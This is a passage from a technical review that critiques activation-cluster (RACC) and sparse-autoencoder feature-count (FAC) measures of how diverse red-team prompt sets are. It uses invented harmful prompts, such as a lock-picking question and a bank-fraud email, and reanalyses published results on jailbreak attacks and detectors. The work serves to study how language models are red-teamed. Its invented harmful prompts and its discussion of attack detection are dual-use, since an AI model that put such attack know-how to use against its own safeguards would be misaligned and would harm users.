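The other rows support Wei and colleagues' claims less well. The claim that RACC is insensitive to paraphrases is nearly true on SorryBench, but on ORBench paraphrases raised RACC by about 60 per cent as much as new prompts did. Paraphrases raised Top-K Feature Coverage slightly more than new prompts did (15.36 against 15.19 per cent). Some of Vicuna's paraphrases may have drifted in meaning, which would explain part of the rise.

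Wei and colleagues also say that successful attacks raise RACC more than plain expansion does, but on Vicuna with SorryBench the gains were nearly equal, at 7.63 and 7.62 per cent. On the three criteria that consider each direction separately, attacks gained less than plain expansion, at 4.95 against 7.06 per cent. Attacks raised SCC more, by 5.36 against 3.57 per cent, but on a list of 32 clusters that is only about one and a half extra clusters against one.

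Their tests of other settings, all on Vicuna, mostly gave the opposite result. They tried three values of the main parameter for each of the six criteria on both benchmarks, for 36 comparisons of attacks with plain expansion. Plain expansion raised coverage more in 29, attacks raised it more in 4, and 3 were ties. Yet the accompanying text describes the gain from attacks as consistently and substantially larger for the criteria that treat each direction separately.

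Random variation may explain some of the disagreement. Three of Wei and colleagues' tables include Vicuna on SorryBench at the default settings, but they give different average gains from paraphrases: 1.30, 2.79 and 6.35 per cent. In the third table, plain expansion gained only 7.65 per cent, so paraphrases gained almost as much as new prompts. The main results include no measure of spread, so differences of a few percentage points are too small to trust.

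A measure's weak response to successful attacks matters less for diversity than for Wei and colleagues' broader purpose, because a successful attack need not differ more from the rest of a set than a failed one. Ren and colleagues found a similarly weak response when they measured neuron coverage in text classifiers and other language models. Altered inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32 per cent more than altered inputs that did not, so nearly all of the gain came from the inputs being new.

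### How strong the neuron baseline is

Neuron coverage did badly in these tests partly because the plain suites already activated 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons, so coverage could hardly rise. Wei and colleagues used the threshold of 0.25 that Zhou and colleagues had chosen for Llama-2. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, ordinary requests activated about half of the attention-layer neurons at that threshold.

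Ren and colleagues compared a varied set of test inputs with an equally large, repetitive set made by slightly altering a small sample of those inputs. On BERT, an older language model, both sets had a coverage score of 1.000 at a threshold of 0.25, but at 0.75 the varied set scored 0.830 and the repetitive one 0.657. Across several criteria and three models, coverage ranked the varied set, the repetitive set and a larger repetitive set in the expected order in 26 of 33 classification tests. Most of the failures occurred at low thresholds or on criteria sensitive to input order. Counting neurons can therefore detect repetition when the threshold suits the model, but the count would still respond to harmless prompts.

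Another baseline, which counts distinct patterns of most-active neurons, failed in the opposite way. On Qwen with SorryBench, it gave 200 for the plain suite and rose by exactly 25 per cent whichever prompts Wei and colleagues added. Each of the 200 original prompts and the 50 added ones probably had its own pattern, in which case the count measured only the size of the set.

Wei and colleagues also used coverage to select from a pool of prompts, half of which were paraphrases or harmless. They ranked batches of prompts by how much coverage each would add. After they had taken half of the SorryBench batches, the score for useful prompts averaged 0.70 with RACC and 0.25 with neuron counts. Picking at random should give about 0.50, so RACC beat chance by about 0.20, much less than its 0.45 lead over neuron counts.

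### Sensitivity to the number of harm categories

The best evidence that RACC measures diversity comes from an experiment with sets of 100 ORBench prompts drawn from 2, 5 or 10 harm categories. Going from 2 categories to 5 raised the average of the three compositional criteria (clusters, pairs and boundaries) by 27.96 per cent, and going from 2 to 10 raised it by 71.81 per cent. The neuron average changed by −3.93 and +1.12 per cent respectively. On Qwen, the number of clusters reached rose from about 8 of the 32 to about 16.

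These differences are far larger than those between attacks and plain expansion, and they are in the same direction in all three models. The neuron average again includes neuron coverage, which started at 0.99, near its maximum. The result also depends on the calibration set, which Wei and colleagues normally balance across the benchmark's categories. RACC's list then spans all ten kinds of harm, so a prompt set that omits eight of them leaves much of the list uncovered.

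A tester who already has category labels could detect the same thing by counting categories, as Wang and colleagues do with their grid. RACC would be worth the extra work if it also detected variety within a category, or between prompts that nobody has labelled. The experiment varied only the number of labelled categories, so it doesn't show whether RACC can do either.

### Harms outside the calibration set

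Wei and colleagues then tested what happens when the calibration set and the test set concern different harms. They divided the ten ORBench categories into five pairs and calibrated RACC on one pair at a time. Every test set had 100 prompts from two categories. Compared with test sets whose categories were both in the calibration set, the compositional average was 13.55 per cent lower when only one was and 34.24 per cent lower when neither was. The average of all six criteria fell less, by 25.10 per cent.

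They read the fall as precision, since RACC responds to the concepts they calibrated it on. That reading is fair, and it would suit a tester who cares only about a known list of harms. But the sets were the same size and drew on the same number of categories, so there is no particular reason to think the unfamiliar ones were less diverse. RACC undercounted them because their harms were not in the calibration set. If a tester calibrated it on burglary and weapons, E's attempt at bank fraud would probably add less than it should, and so would any harm nobody had thought of yet.

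This happens because RACC's projection keeps only a prompt's position along the 64 directions in which the calibration prompts varied. If an unfamiliar harm changes the activation in some other direction, the projection removes that change before RACC compares the prompt with any cluster or threshold. Cluster Boundary Coverage is meant to detect prompts far from every centre, but it measures distance after the projection, so it misses these changes too. It fell by 43.42 per cent on the unfamiliar harms, more than any other criterion.

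A tester who saw only a low score could therefore easily mistake a set of new kinds of attack for a repetitive one. The drop in the compositional average from ten categories to two works out at roughly 42 per cent, not much more than the 34 per cent drop for unfamiliar harms, though the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different calibration sets.

Zhou and colleagues had a related problem when they used clusters to detect attacks. They computed cluster centres from a set of ordinary requests and a set of jailbreaks, then classified new prompts by their distance to those centres. On Llama-2, the detector flagged all 817 harmless questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions, as attacks. On Pythia-12B, it classified 99 per cent of the same questions correctly but missed every attack that used an algorithmic suffix. Measuring coverage is a different task, but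 it also uses centres from one collection to sort prompts from another.

### Small lists fill up

RACC's lists are short, and a short list soon runs out of items to reach. If M clusters were equally likely and a set had n independent prompts, the expected coverage would be

1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ

If all clusters were equally likely, 100 prompts would be expected to reach 0.96 of 32 clusters, and 200 prompts over 0.99. With 1,000 clusters, 200 prompts would reach only 0.18. Real clusters are not equally likely, so coverage grows more slowly, but the plain SorryBench suite still reached 0.88 of Vicuna's clusters. Adding prompts to that suite could therefore raise SCC by at most about 14 per cent. A red-team set of several thousand prompts would probably reach nearly every cluster, however diverse it was.

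Using more clusters can leave more room for expansion to increase coverage. On Vicuna with ORBench, the plain suite covered 0.94 of the clusters when there were 16, and plain expansion added 3.45 per cent. With 64 clusters, the plain suite covered 0.62 and plain expansion added 10.77 per cent. Coverage on SorryBench changed less regularly, at 0.95, 0.78 and 0.79 for 16, 32 and 64 clusters. With only 100 calibration prompts, 64 clusters would average fewer than two prompts each, which is little evidence that a cluster represents anything general.

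A threshold that is too low can also push coverage scores close to their maximum. On Qwen, the plain suites scored 0.99 and 1.00 on SFC and 1.00 on Pairwise Concept Coverage for both benchmarks. Scores on the two criteria could therefore differ little between suites there, yet both criteria still count towards the average. The scores are probably this high because Qwen's values along the 64 directions are larger than the other models', so they easily pass a threshold of 5. On Vicuna with SorryBench, SFC for one plain suite was 0.72 at a threshold of 3, 0.52 at 5 and 0.20 at 8.

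Wei and colleagues propose a variant, AdaRACC, that sets the thresholds from the calibration set. For SFC, the threshold is the 90th percentile of the absolute values of the calibration positions. This should adjust for differences in scale between models, but they report AdaRACC results only on Vicuna, where SFC did not fill up even without this change.

### Missing baselines

Wei and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their models have at most 13 billion parameters, and applying the method to a closed model requires access to its activations. Their suites are artificial, and errors or gaps in the benchmark's categories affect the scores. They leave other languages to future work, so their results do not show whether C, the German version of A, would count as a repeat of A.

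The paper's discussion of limits does not mention the choice of baselines, all five of which are counts or statistics of neurons. The experiments include no Self-BLEU, embedding distance or Vendi Score, so they cannot show that activations are a better basis for measuring diversity than text. The most direct check would be to keep the calibration set, the 64 components and the 32 clusters, but replace the target's activations with vectors from an ordinary sentence-embedding model. This version might well pass the test with 2, 5 and 10 categories, because kinds of harm differ in subject and sentence embeddings separate subjects well. If it did as well as RACC, that test would give no reason to use the target's activations.

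## Counting the dictionary features that a prompt set activates

Clustering puts each prompt in one group, so a German question about locks must go either with other German texts or with other questions about locks. In a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the same prompt can activate separate features for German, locks and questions. A tester can then count the features that at least one prompt in the set activates. Researchers have developed such counts mainly for choosing training data, but the procedure works the same way on red-team prompts.

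### From a prompt to a count

*Less is Enough* describes one version in detail and calls it Feature Activation Coverage (FAC). The target is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and the dictionary has 65,536 features, which the SAE learned from about 711,000 user queries. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the prompt through the target and record the residual-stream activation at each token at layer 16.
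2. Encode each activation with the SAE, which is of the Top-K type with k = 20.
3. For each feature, take its largest value at any token of the prompt. This step is called max pooling.
4. Treat the feature as active on the prompt if that value is above a threshold δ, which is 0 by default.
5. Take the union over all the prompts, so that a feature counts once however many prompts activate it.

If zᵢ(x, t) is the value of feature i at token t of prompt x, the pooled value is

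gᵢ(x) = max over t ≥ t₀ of zᵢ(x, t)

where t₀ is the first token after the fixed text that the chat template puts before the user's message. For a set of texts S and a list R of features relevant to the task,

F(S) = { i in R : gᵢ(x) > δ for some x in S }

FAC(S) = |F(S)| / |F(anchor set)|

A language model selects the features in R by evaluating the texts that activate each feature most. The anchor set is a reference collection of texts. The ratio can exceed 1 because S may activate relevant features that no text in the anchor set activates.

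Max pooling followed by a threshold counts a feature if it passes the threshold at any token. Suppose a feature has a value of 3 at one token out of ten and 0 at the others. Its maximum is 3 and its average is 0.3, so a threshold of 1 would count it after max pooling but not after averaging. Max pooling therefore keeps features that are active only on a short phrase in a long prompt, but it also counts a feature that was active at one token by accident.

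*Less is Enough* compared SAEs at layers 8, 16 and 24, and the one at layer 8 reconstructed activations worst. It uses layer 16 rather than layer 24 because layer 16 is further from the output, where activations specialise in predicting the next token, and because layer 16 gave better results in training a toxicity classifier. Neither reason shows that layer 16 is the best layer for telling red-team prompts apart.

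### The invented prompts in a dictionary of twelve features

Suppose a dictionary has only 12 features, and the six invented prompts activate them as follows.

| Feature | A (lock question) | B (paraphrase) | C (German) | D (burglar story) | E (bank email) | F (bread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Locks | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |
| 2 Break-in intent | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |
| 3 Request for instructions | ● | ● | ● | | | ● |
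| 4 German | | | ● | | | |
| 5 Fiction | | | | ● | | |
| 6 Email format | | | | | ● | |
| 7 Impersonation | | | | | ● | |
| 8 Baking | | | | | | ● |
| 9 Harmful request | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| 10 Question | ● | | ● | | | ● |
| 11 Poisoning | | | | | | |
| 12 (never active) | | | | | | |

The prompt set activates 10 of the 12 features. Feature 11 is active on other texts but on none of these prompts, and feature 12 is never active on any text.

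The same table gives the Jaccard similarity between two prompts, calculated in the same way as the word overlap but using their active features instead of their words. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to group texts. The next table compares the feature overlap with the word overlap.

| Prompt compared with A | Word overlap | Feature overlap | Features that A lacks |
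|---|---|---|---|
| B (paraphrase) | 0.20 | 0.80 | none |
| C (German) | 0 | 0.83 | German |
| D (burglar story) | 0.22 | 0.50 | fiction |
| E (bank email) | 0 | 0.14 | email format, impersonation |
| F (bread) | 0.31 | 0.33 | baking |

B and C are now closest to A, as they should be, but only because the example gives them suitable features. Real dictionaries may do worse, and Jiang and colleagues caution that SAEs are not optimised to represent similarity. Even here, the harmless prompt F adds one new feature to A, as many as C or D does. F is also closer to A than the fraudulent email E is, because A and F are both questions that ask for instructions.

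### Long prompts activate more features

Each token can add features to a prompt's list but cannot remove any. At 20 features per token, a prompt of 10 tokens can activate at most 200 features. A prompt of 178 tokens, the average length of the queries that trained FAC's dictionary, can activate up to 3,560. Real counts are lower because tokens in the same prompt share features, but length still has a large effect. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and the number of features it activated in Alpaca, a collection of instructions and replies.

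Yang and colleagues take this as support for the idea that longer replies contain more for a model to learn. That may be true, but counts would rise with length even if long texts were no richer. Suppose a feature has a 1 per cent chance of being active at each token, independently of the other tokens. Its chance of being active at least once in T tokens is

1 − 0.99ᵀ

which is about 10 per cent for 10 tokens and 83 per cent for 178. A tester could likewise raise the count by pasting a bread recipe after prompt A, without testing anything new about locks.

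Repeated padding is less of a problem. If a thousand prompts begin with the same long role-play, the first prompt adds the role-play's features to the union, and the others add few or no new features from it. A reused template therefore adds little to the count after its first use, but the features of long passages that differ from prompt to prompt are counted in full, whether or not those passages matter to the request.

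The simplest correction is to compare prompt sets with the same total number of tokens, instead of the same number of prompts. Matching the mix of lengths is stricter. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, a method for selecting training conversations, sort the candidates into bins by length and limit how many the selection may take from each. The limit for bin b is proportional to

(mean length in bin b)^τ

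so τ = 0 gives every bin the same limit and a higher τ allows more long conversations. They added the limits because their automatic quality scorer favours short examples, but a tester could use the same kind of quota to give two red-team sets the same mix of lengths before counting features.

Cui and colleagues also avoid pooling over tokens by applying the SAE to a single embedding of the whole conversation, so a conversation does not gain features merely by having more tokens. If the embedding comes from a separate model, the features describe how that model represents the text, not how the target does, which is a drawback for red-teaming. Using only the target's activation at the last token would also limit each prompt to 20 features, but would miss any feature active only earlier in the prompt.

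### Templates, punctuation and weak activations

A chat template surrounds every prompt with the same markers and often the same system message. The features active on this text add a fixed amount to every set's count in a union, but they can affect overlap much more. If the template activated 20 further features on every invented prompt, the overlap between A and F would rise from 2/6 to 22/26, or 0.85. FAC avoids much of this by pooling only from t₀ onwards, but its formula sets no end point, so it does not exclude markers after the prompt. Yang and colleagues remove the marker that begins each text because they consider it useless and even harmful for training an SAE. Jiang and colleagues tell the model that labels their features to ignore activations on the marker that ends a message.

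Other features respond to the form of the user's own text. *Less is Enough* describes a feature whose ten strongest activations were all on the word "According", and Jiang and colleagues list one for punctuation at the end of German sentences. A prompt like C could activate several such features without adding anything about locks.

Formatting features can also determine which prompts a selection method keeps. Yang and colleagues go through instructions from longest to shortest and keep each one that activates at least one feature missing from the selection so far. With the invented dictionary, this rule would keep all six prompts. It would start with B and later keep A, because A activates the feature for questions, which B does not. In alphabetical order, the rule would drop B, because A already activates every feature that B does.

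FAC's list of relevant features excludes many formatting features. For toxicity detection, the judging model rejected the "According" feature and one for dates, but accepted one for questions about robbery and burglary. In the invented dictionary, a judge might accept the features for break-in intent, impersonation, harmful request and poisoning. A would cover two of those four, E would add a third, and F would add none.

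The same filter would also remove the features for German and fiction, so C and D would add nothing either. That would be a mistake if the target is more likely to answer a request in German or in a story. The judge decides whether a feature's content relates to toxicity, but a feature with harmless content can still affect whether an attack works. A tester who wants to measure how much the target's processing varies would need to keep such features, perhaps by counting content features and framing features separately.

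Weak activations also inflate the count. The SAE keeps up to 20 features at every token, even where only a few are strong, and with a threshold of 0 each one counts if its value is positive. FAC's dictionary averages 19.41 active features rather than 20, probably because some of the 20 largest entries are zero. An SAE that keeps 40 entries averages 37.68, so the limit chosen in training directly affects how many features a prompt can activate.

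A higher threshold removes faint activations, but it also removes real features that activate only faintly. Yang and colleagues use a threshold of 10, while *Less is Enough* tries values from 0 to 4. These thresholds are not comparable, because the two dictionaries have different sizes and come from different layers, where activations can differ in scale. Even within one dictionary, FAC changes considerably with the threshold.

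### Weighted counts

A binary count treats a feature that one prompt activates in the same way as a feature that every prompt activates. Weighted counts use more of the information, but some of them no longer measure diversity. Let nᵢ be the number of prompts, out of N, that activate feature i. The simplest frequency-weighted count adds up the frequencies:

frequency-weighted count = Σ nᵢ / N

This measure is the average number of active features per prompt. The six invented prompts have 25 activations in total, so they score 25/6, or about 4.17. Six copies of C, which activates six features, would score 6, so the more repetitive set would score higher.

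Magnitude weighting replaces each yes-or-no activation with its strength. This counts weak activations less without a sharp cut-off, but a simple sum of average strengths has the same problem with copies. One feature with a value of 50 would also count as much as fifty features with a value of 1, although a larger value doesn't necessarily mean that the feature matters more to the reply.

*Less is Enough* compared binary FAC with frequency-weighted and magnitude-weighted variants, which it describes without formulas. It reports coverage of 81.78 per cent for the binary version, 79.44 for frequency and 83.65 for magnitude. These figures match 175, 170 and 179 of the 214 features that the starting data lacked, so they look like unweighted counts of covered features. The differences between the resulting toxicity classifiers were also small, well within the variation between runs of the main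 experiment. The comparison suggests that weighting made little difference to the training data that FAC helped to generate, but it doesn't show that weighted scores would rank prompt sets in the same order as binary ones.

Rarity weighting gives more credit for features that few texts activate. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, use it to choose examples during training, mostly for image classifiers. They score example x as

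rarity score(x) = sum of 1/nᵢ over the features i that x activates

where nᵢ comes from the whole dataset. The score is closely related to the binary count. Across the dataset, feature i contributes 1/nᵢ for each of the nᵢ examples that activate it, which comes to 1. The examples' scores therefore add up to the number of features that the dataset activates at least once, and the method amounts to dividing the binary count among the examples.

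For the invented set, the scores are 2.28 for C, 2.20 for E, 1.70 for D, 1.58 for F, 1.28 for A and 0.95 for B, which add up to 10. B comes last, which is reasonable for a paraphrase. But the bread question F scores higher than A, and C comes first mainly because no other prompt is in German. An accidental activation can also receive the full weight of 1 if it occurs in only one prompt. To find typical examples, Zhou, Hua and colleagues instead divide each common feature's contribution by the number of classes in which it appears. A tester could use that weight to reduce the influence of features that are active on every kind of request.

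Cui and colleagues take a position between counting a feature once and counting it every time. They add up the strengths of feature i over the selected conversations to get a total tᵢ, and the feature contributes

φ(tᵢ) = (tᵢ + ε)^γ − ε^γ, with 0 < γ < 1

where ε is a small constant. Each further activation of the same feature adds less than the one before. If ε is 0, values of γ close to 0 give nearly the binary count, and values close to 1 give nearly the plain sum of strengths. The table applies these counts to the invented set and to six copies of C, assuming that every activation has a strength of 1.

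| Count | Prompts A to F | Six copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 10 | 6 |
| Frequency-weighted | 4.17 | 6 |
| Diminishing returns, γ = 0.2 | 11.58 | 8.59 |
| Diminishing returns, γ = 0.5 | 14.97 | 14.70 |

With γ = 0.5, six copies of prompt C score almost as well as six different prompts, because C activates more features than most of the others. A tester would need a low γ to discourage repetition. Cui and colleagues also multiply each conversation's strengths by a quality weight. Red-teaming could use a harmfulness score instead, which would reduce F's contribution while leaving the features for German and fiction in the count.

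### Combinations of features

The union shows which features a set activates but not which ones occur together in a prompt. Suppose a tester adds a German version of the burglar story, which activates the features for locks, break-in intent, German, fiction and harmful request. The count stays at 10 because earlier prompts have already activated all five features, including German in C and fiction in D. But no earlier prompt combined German with fiction, and the target may handle a German story differently from a German question or an English story.

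Counting pairs of features would register the difference. The six invented prompts activate 23 distinct pairs, and the German story adds one more, German with fiction. But a dictionary of 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion possible pairs, most of which probably never occur. Pair counts are also more sensitive to prompt length than feature counts are, because doubling the number of active features in a prompt roughly quadruples its pairs.

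Jiang and colleagues look instead for pairs that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ] / (−ln p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of texts that activate feature i, and p(i, j) is the share that activate both features. NPMI is 0 if the two features are independent and 1 if they occur only together. The method finds surprising pairs by keeping those with a high NPMI but dissimilar labels. In a test, ten artificial texts with planted combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, were mixed into 990 ordinary texts. The method recovered the planted combinations, while a language model that read the texts directly found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

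This measure can show a tester which features a prompt set fails to separate. In the invented set, locks and break-in intent have an NPMI of 1, because every prompt about locks also suggests a break-in. The set therefore cannot show whether the target would refuse a locksmith's innocent question. Counting the union of active features misses this gap, since both features count as covered.

### Features on the prompt and on the reply

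FAC's default count for queries uses activations on the prompt, which mostly show what the target has detected in the text. They may also contain early signs of how it will respond, especially at the last tokens, but they don't fully show what it goes on to do. The target might detect break-in intent in both A and D, then refuse A and write the story D requests. Features on the replies could show this difference more clearly, for instance if one feature activates on refusals and another on step-by-step instructions.

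Jiang and colleagues used features of prompts and replies together. In 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model, they found that features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts occurred with features for "hope" in the replies. The cause was the sentence "I hope it is correct", which appeared in answers to maths problems. They then gave Tulu-3 new prompts and found that it had learned to write the sentence, particularly when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes even for programming questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never wrote it, so features of the prompts alone would not have shown this difference between the models.

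Jiang and colleagues compute all their features with a separate "reader" model, even when another model wrote the reply, so the features describe the reply's text rather than the computation that produced it. Measuring that computation requires the target model's own activations and an SAE trained on them. A tester can get the activations later by running the finished exchange through the target again.

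Counting features on replies has its own problems. If the target refuses A, B, C and E in nearly the same words, the four replies will activate mostly the same features, even though the requests range from burglary to fraud. A long answer can also activate many more features than a short refusal, so the count would tend to rise whenever the target complied. Randomly sampled replies also differ between runs, so the same prompt set could get a different score each time. Reporting the prompt and reply counts separately would at least show whether a high score came from varied requests or from a few long answers.

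## Whether feature counts predict more than text and embedding measures

Feature counts require a trained dictionary and access to the target's activations, so they are worth using only if they predict something that text and embedding measures miss. The most direct comparison is in *Less is Enough*, which studied training data rather than red-team prompts. The paper introduced FAC, the share of task-relevant features that a set of texts activates. It compared synthetic data sets, each generated by a different method, and tested whether those with higher FAC trained better models.

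Their main task was detecting toxic requests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a classifier on ordinary requests for help, which they labelled safe, and red-team prompts, which they labelled toxic. Each generation method supplied a further 200 examples. They tested the classifier on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' queries with human labels. About 209 of the 2,853 queries in the test set (7.33 per cent) are toxic.

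### What AUPRC measures

The metric for this task is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The classifier gives each query a score and flags queries that score above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged queries that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic queries that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

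A common way to calculate AUPRC is to sort the queries from the highest score to the lowest, note the precision at each toxic query, and take the average. If two of ten queries are toxic and the classifier ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the AUPRC is 75 per cent. A perfect ranking scores 100 per cent, and a random one scores about the share of toxic queries, which is 7.33 per cent here. Plain accuracy would be less useful, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 92.67 per cent of the time.

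### Correlations across synthetic data sets

The table gives the correlation (Pearson's r) between each diversity measure and AUPRC. Bigram entropy is high when the two-word sequences in a set occur about equally often. Part-of-speech distinct-2 is distinct-2 calculated on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, instead of words.

| Measure | Correlation with AUPRC |
|---|---|
| FAC | 0.95 in the main text, about 0.93 in the appendix |
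| Bigram entropy | about 0.57 |
| Distinct-1 | about −0.58 |
| Distinct-2 | about −0.33 |
| Part-of-speech distinct-2 | about −0.66 |
| Self-BLEU | weakly positive |
| Embedding dispersion, including mean cosine distance | weak and inconsistent |

On these figures, a tester who chose data by distinct-1 would tend to pick the worse sets, while one who used FAC would rank the sets almost correctly. The figures are given without the number of data sets they are based on. A plot on the project page for *Less is Enough* has one point per generation method, and the main results list eight synthetic sets, so there are probably eight points. Eight is consistent with the reported rank correlation of 0.90 for FAC, but so are nine and ten.

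The usual 95 per cent interval for a correlation from n points is

tanh( artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3) )

With eight points, the interval for FAC runs from 0.74 to 0.99, so its correlation is unlikely to be chance. The interval for bigram entropy runs from −0.23 to 0.91, and the one for distinct-1 from −0.91 to 0.21, so these data can't establish whether either text measure helps or hurts. The evidence that FAC tracks AUPRC is much stronger than the evidence that text measures don't.

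The FAC correlation also depends heavily on three of the eight sets: Magpie, with an AUPRC of 44.18, SynAlign, with 58.83, and the FAC method's own set, with 62.60. These three account for about 92 per cent of the variance in AUPRC, and the FAC method's set alone accounts for 45 per cent. The other five have AUPRCs between 49.47 and 52.11, with standard deviations of 3.04 to 6.36 between training runs, so their order is mostly noise.

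That set was bound to have a high FAC. The method finds relevant features that the starting data lacks, has a language model write examples for each, and keeps the examples that activate the feature. Its reported FAC appears to be the share of those missing features that its examples activate. A fairer test of prediction would leave this set out, or use only sets that were not built to score well on FAC.

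How the sets rank also depends on how the classifier is trained. The AUPRCs above come from training with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers. The researchers also ran a head-only version, which freezes the model and trains only the final classifying layer. SynAlign's set comes second of eight with LoRA but second from last with head-only training. Across the seven methods tested both ways, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.54. A set's FAC is the same in either case, so FAC can't agree closely with both rankings.

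On the other tasks, FAC's correlation with performance is 0.85 for predicting which replies people prefer, 0.72 for following instructions, and 0.88 and 0.79 for steering a model towards or away from flattery and self-preservation, respectively. The steering figures deserve little weight because they use only five and seven missing features, so FAC can take only six or eight values, and because some of the steering scores have standard deviations larger than their averages. The text and embedding measures have published correlations only for toxicity.

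Even there, the comparison isn't quite fair, because FAC counts only features that GPT-4o mini has labelled as relevant to toxicity, whereas distinct-1 and cosine distance respond to any variety. A fairer comparison would use a text measure that also focuses on toxicity, such as the number of kinds of crime and abuse that GPT-4o mini identifies when given the examples directly. If that count also correlated at 0.95, the relevance labels would explain FAC's result, not the dictionary.

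### Clusters against features

*Less is Enough* also directly compares three ways of generating synthetic data, each with the same budget. This test is more informative because the researchers chose what to generate instead of comparing existing methods. In the first arm, they grouped the model's raw activations by k-means and generated examples for the clusters that the data covered poorly. In the second, they generated examples for randomly chosen dictionary features. In the third, they used the full method, which targets missing relevant features.

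| What guided the generation | AUPRC | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.97 | |
| Clusters of raw activations | 45.57 | 6.60 |
| Random SAE features | 50.61 | 11.64 |
| Missing relevant SAE features | 62.60 | 23.63 |

The full method beats clusters by 17.03 points. Of this lead, 5.04 points come from replacing clusters with random features, and the other 11.99 come from targeting. These results have no standard deviations, but if the runs vary as much as in the main experiment, a 5-point difference could easily be chance.

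The comparison may also have put clusters at a disadvantage. The full method used GPT-4o mini to summarise the features and judge their relevance. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed that 84 per cent of the chosen features were relevant. The description of the cluster method doesn't mention relevance labels, although GPT-4o mini could easily produce them by reading the ten texts nearest each centre. It also doesn't give the number of clusters.

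The 12-point gain from targeting has a similar problem, because the targeted features differ from random ones in being both relevant and missing from the data. Two more experimental arms would separate these effects, one using relevant features that the data already covers and one using irrelevant features that it lacks. If relevance explains most of the gain, labelled clusters might do as well as features.

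Of the two weaker arms, random features do about as well as Alpaca (50.59), a method in the main experiment that simply prompts a language model for more examples. Clusters do worse than every competing method in that experiment except Magpie, which is a reason to doubt that the cluster arm was as good as a clustering method can be.

### One baseline under two kinds of training

The LoRA and head-only results have the same baseline, 38.97 with a standard deviation of 2.74. Two separately trained classifiers are unlikely to match to two decimal places. The baseline may be a model without task-specific training, in which case the training method would not affect it. A table that compares "baseline" with "fine-tuned" models is consistent with this explanation.

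Another possibility is that somebody copied the figure from one table to the other. Something similar seems to have happened in the results on predicting people's preferences. The detailed LoRA table lists an average of 64.66 for the full human-labelled data set, with the same score on every subtask as in the head-only table, but the main LoRA table lists 71.21 for it.

If the baseline is really a head-only result, part of the 23.63-point gain comes from LoRA rather than better data. Switching from head-only training to LoRA raises the score for the full human-labelled toxicity data from 44.31 to 49.59 without any synthetic examples. With head-only training, the full method gains 10.15 points over the same baseline.

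The type of training could also affect the comparison between the arms. Ablations on toxicity use head-only training unless the paper states otherwise. The paper doesn't specify head-only or LoRA training for the head-to-head test, but the full method's score there, 62.60, is its LoRA result. The cluster and random arms probably used LoRA as well. If they used head-only training, the matching score for the full method would be 49.12, which is 3.55 points above clusters and 1.49 points below random features.

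### Changing coverage within one method

Better evidence for FAC comes from changing how many features a single method covers. With head-only training, generating examples for 30, 60 and 100 per cent of the missing features gave AUPRCs of 45.60, 46.62 and 49.12. The rise of 3.5 points from 30 to 100 per cent is much larger than the standard deviations, which were about half a point. Covering more features also means generating more examples, but coverage mattered more than the number of examples. The rise was similar when the researchers fixed the total at 200 examples, and going up to 200 examples at 30 per cent coverage added only about half a point.

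They also damaged the method on purpose, by flipping some of GPT-4o mini's relevance labels or by spoiling some of its summaries.

| Damage | FAC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.78 | 62.60 |
| 20% of summaries cut short | 78.97 | 61.75 |
| 10% of labels flipped | 77.10 | 61.55 |
| 20% of labels flipped | 72.90 | 59.69 |
| 20% of summaries swapped for others | 70.56 | 58.85 |

FAC and AUPRC fall in the same order, which is encouraging because one generator produced all five sets. But a wrong summary probably makes the examples worse in other ways, so the fall in FAC may not be what lowered the AUPRC.

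Neither experiment shows that an SAE was necessary. The features have descriptions such as buying drugs or cheating in exams, so covering more features also means covering more topics. A list of topics that someone compiled by reading the data might have worked equally well.

### "Exact by construction"

Alongside these experiments, *Less is Enough* offers a mathematical argument, Proposition G.1, that SAE coverage is "exact by construction" while clusters only approximate it. The argument starts from the relevant features that the anchor set activates. For a set of texts S,

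SAE coverage of feature i = 1 if some text in S activates i, and 0 otherwise

A cluster method has no features, so the proposition assigns it some. Let φ(i) be the cluster that contains the largest share of the anchor texts that activate feature i. Then

cluster coverage of feature i = 1 if some text in S falls in cluster φ(i), and 0 otherwise

Now let E be the share of features on which the two kinds of coverage disagree, and let L be the share that clusters count as covered although no text in S activates them. Every feature in L is also a disagreement, so

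E ≥ L ≥ 0

This is correct, and the invented prompts show how L can be above zero. Suppose most of the German texts in the anchor set are about locks and fall in the same cluster as prompt A. A set containing only prompt A then reaches that cluster, so the cluster method counts the feature for German as covered, even though the set contains no German.

The problem is the premise that a feature is truly covered when a text activates it. This defines true coverage by the SAE's own output, so the SAE has no error by definition. The opposite result is just as easy to prove. We could instead define true coverage as the share of clusters reached, assign each cluster the feature that its texts activate most often, and estimate cluster coverage from the features in S. Clusters would then have zero error by definition, and the SAE's error would be at least zero.

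A set can also have a gap that shows up in the clusters but not in the feature counts. If burglary stories like D have their own cluster, a set with the direct question A and a story about a dragon has no prompt in that cluster. It still activates the features for locks and for fiction, so both features count as covered. Under Proposition G.1, this disagreement counts as the clusters' error, even if burglary stories are the very prompts on which the target fails.

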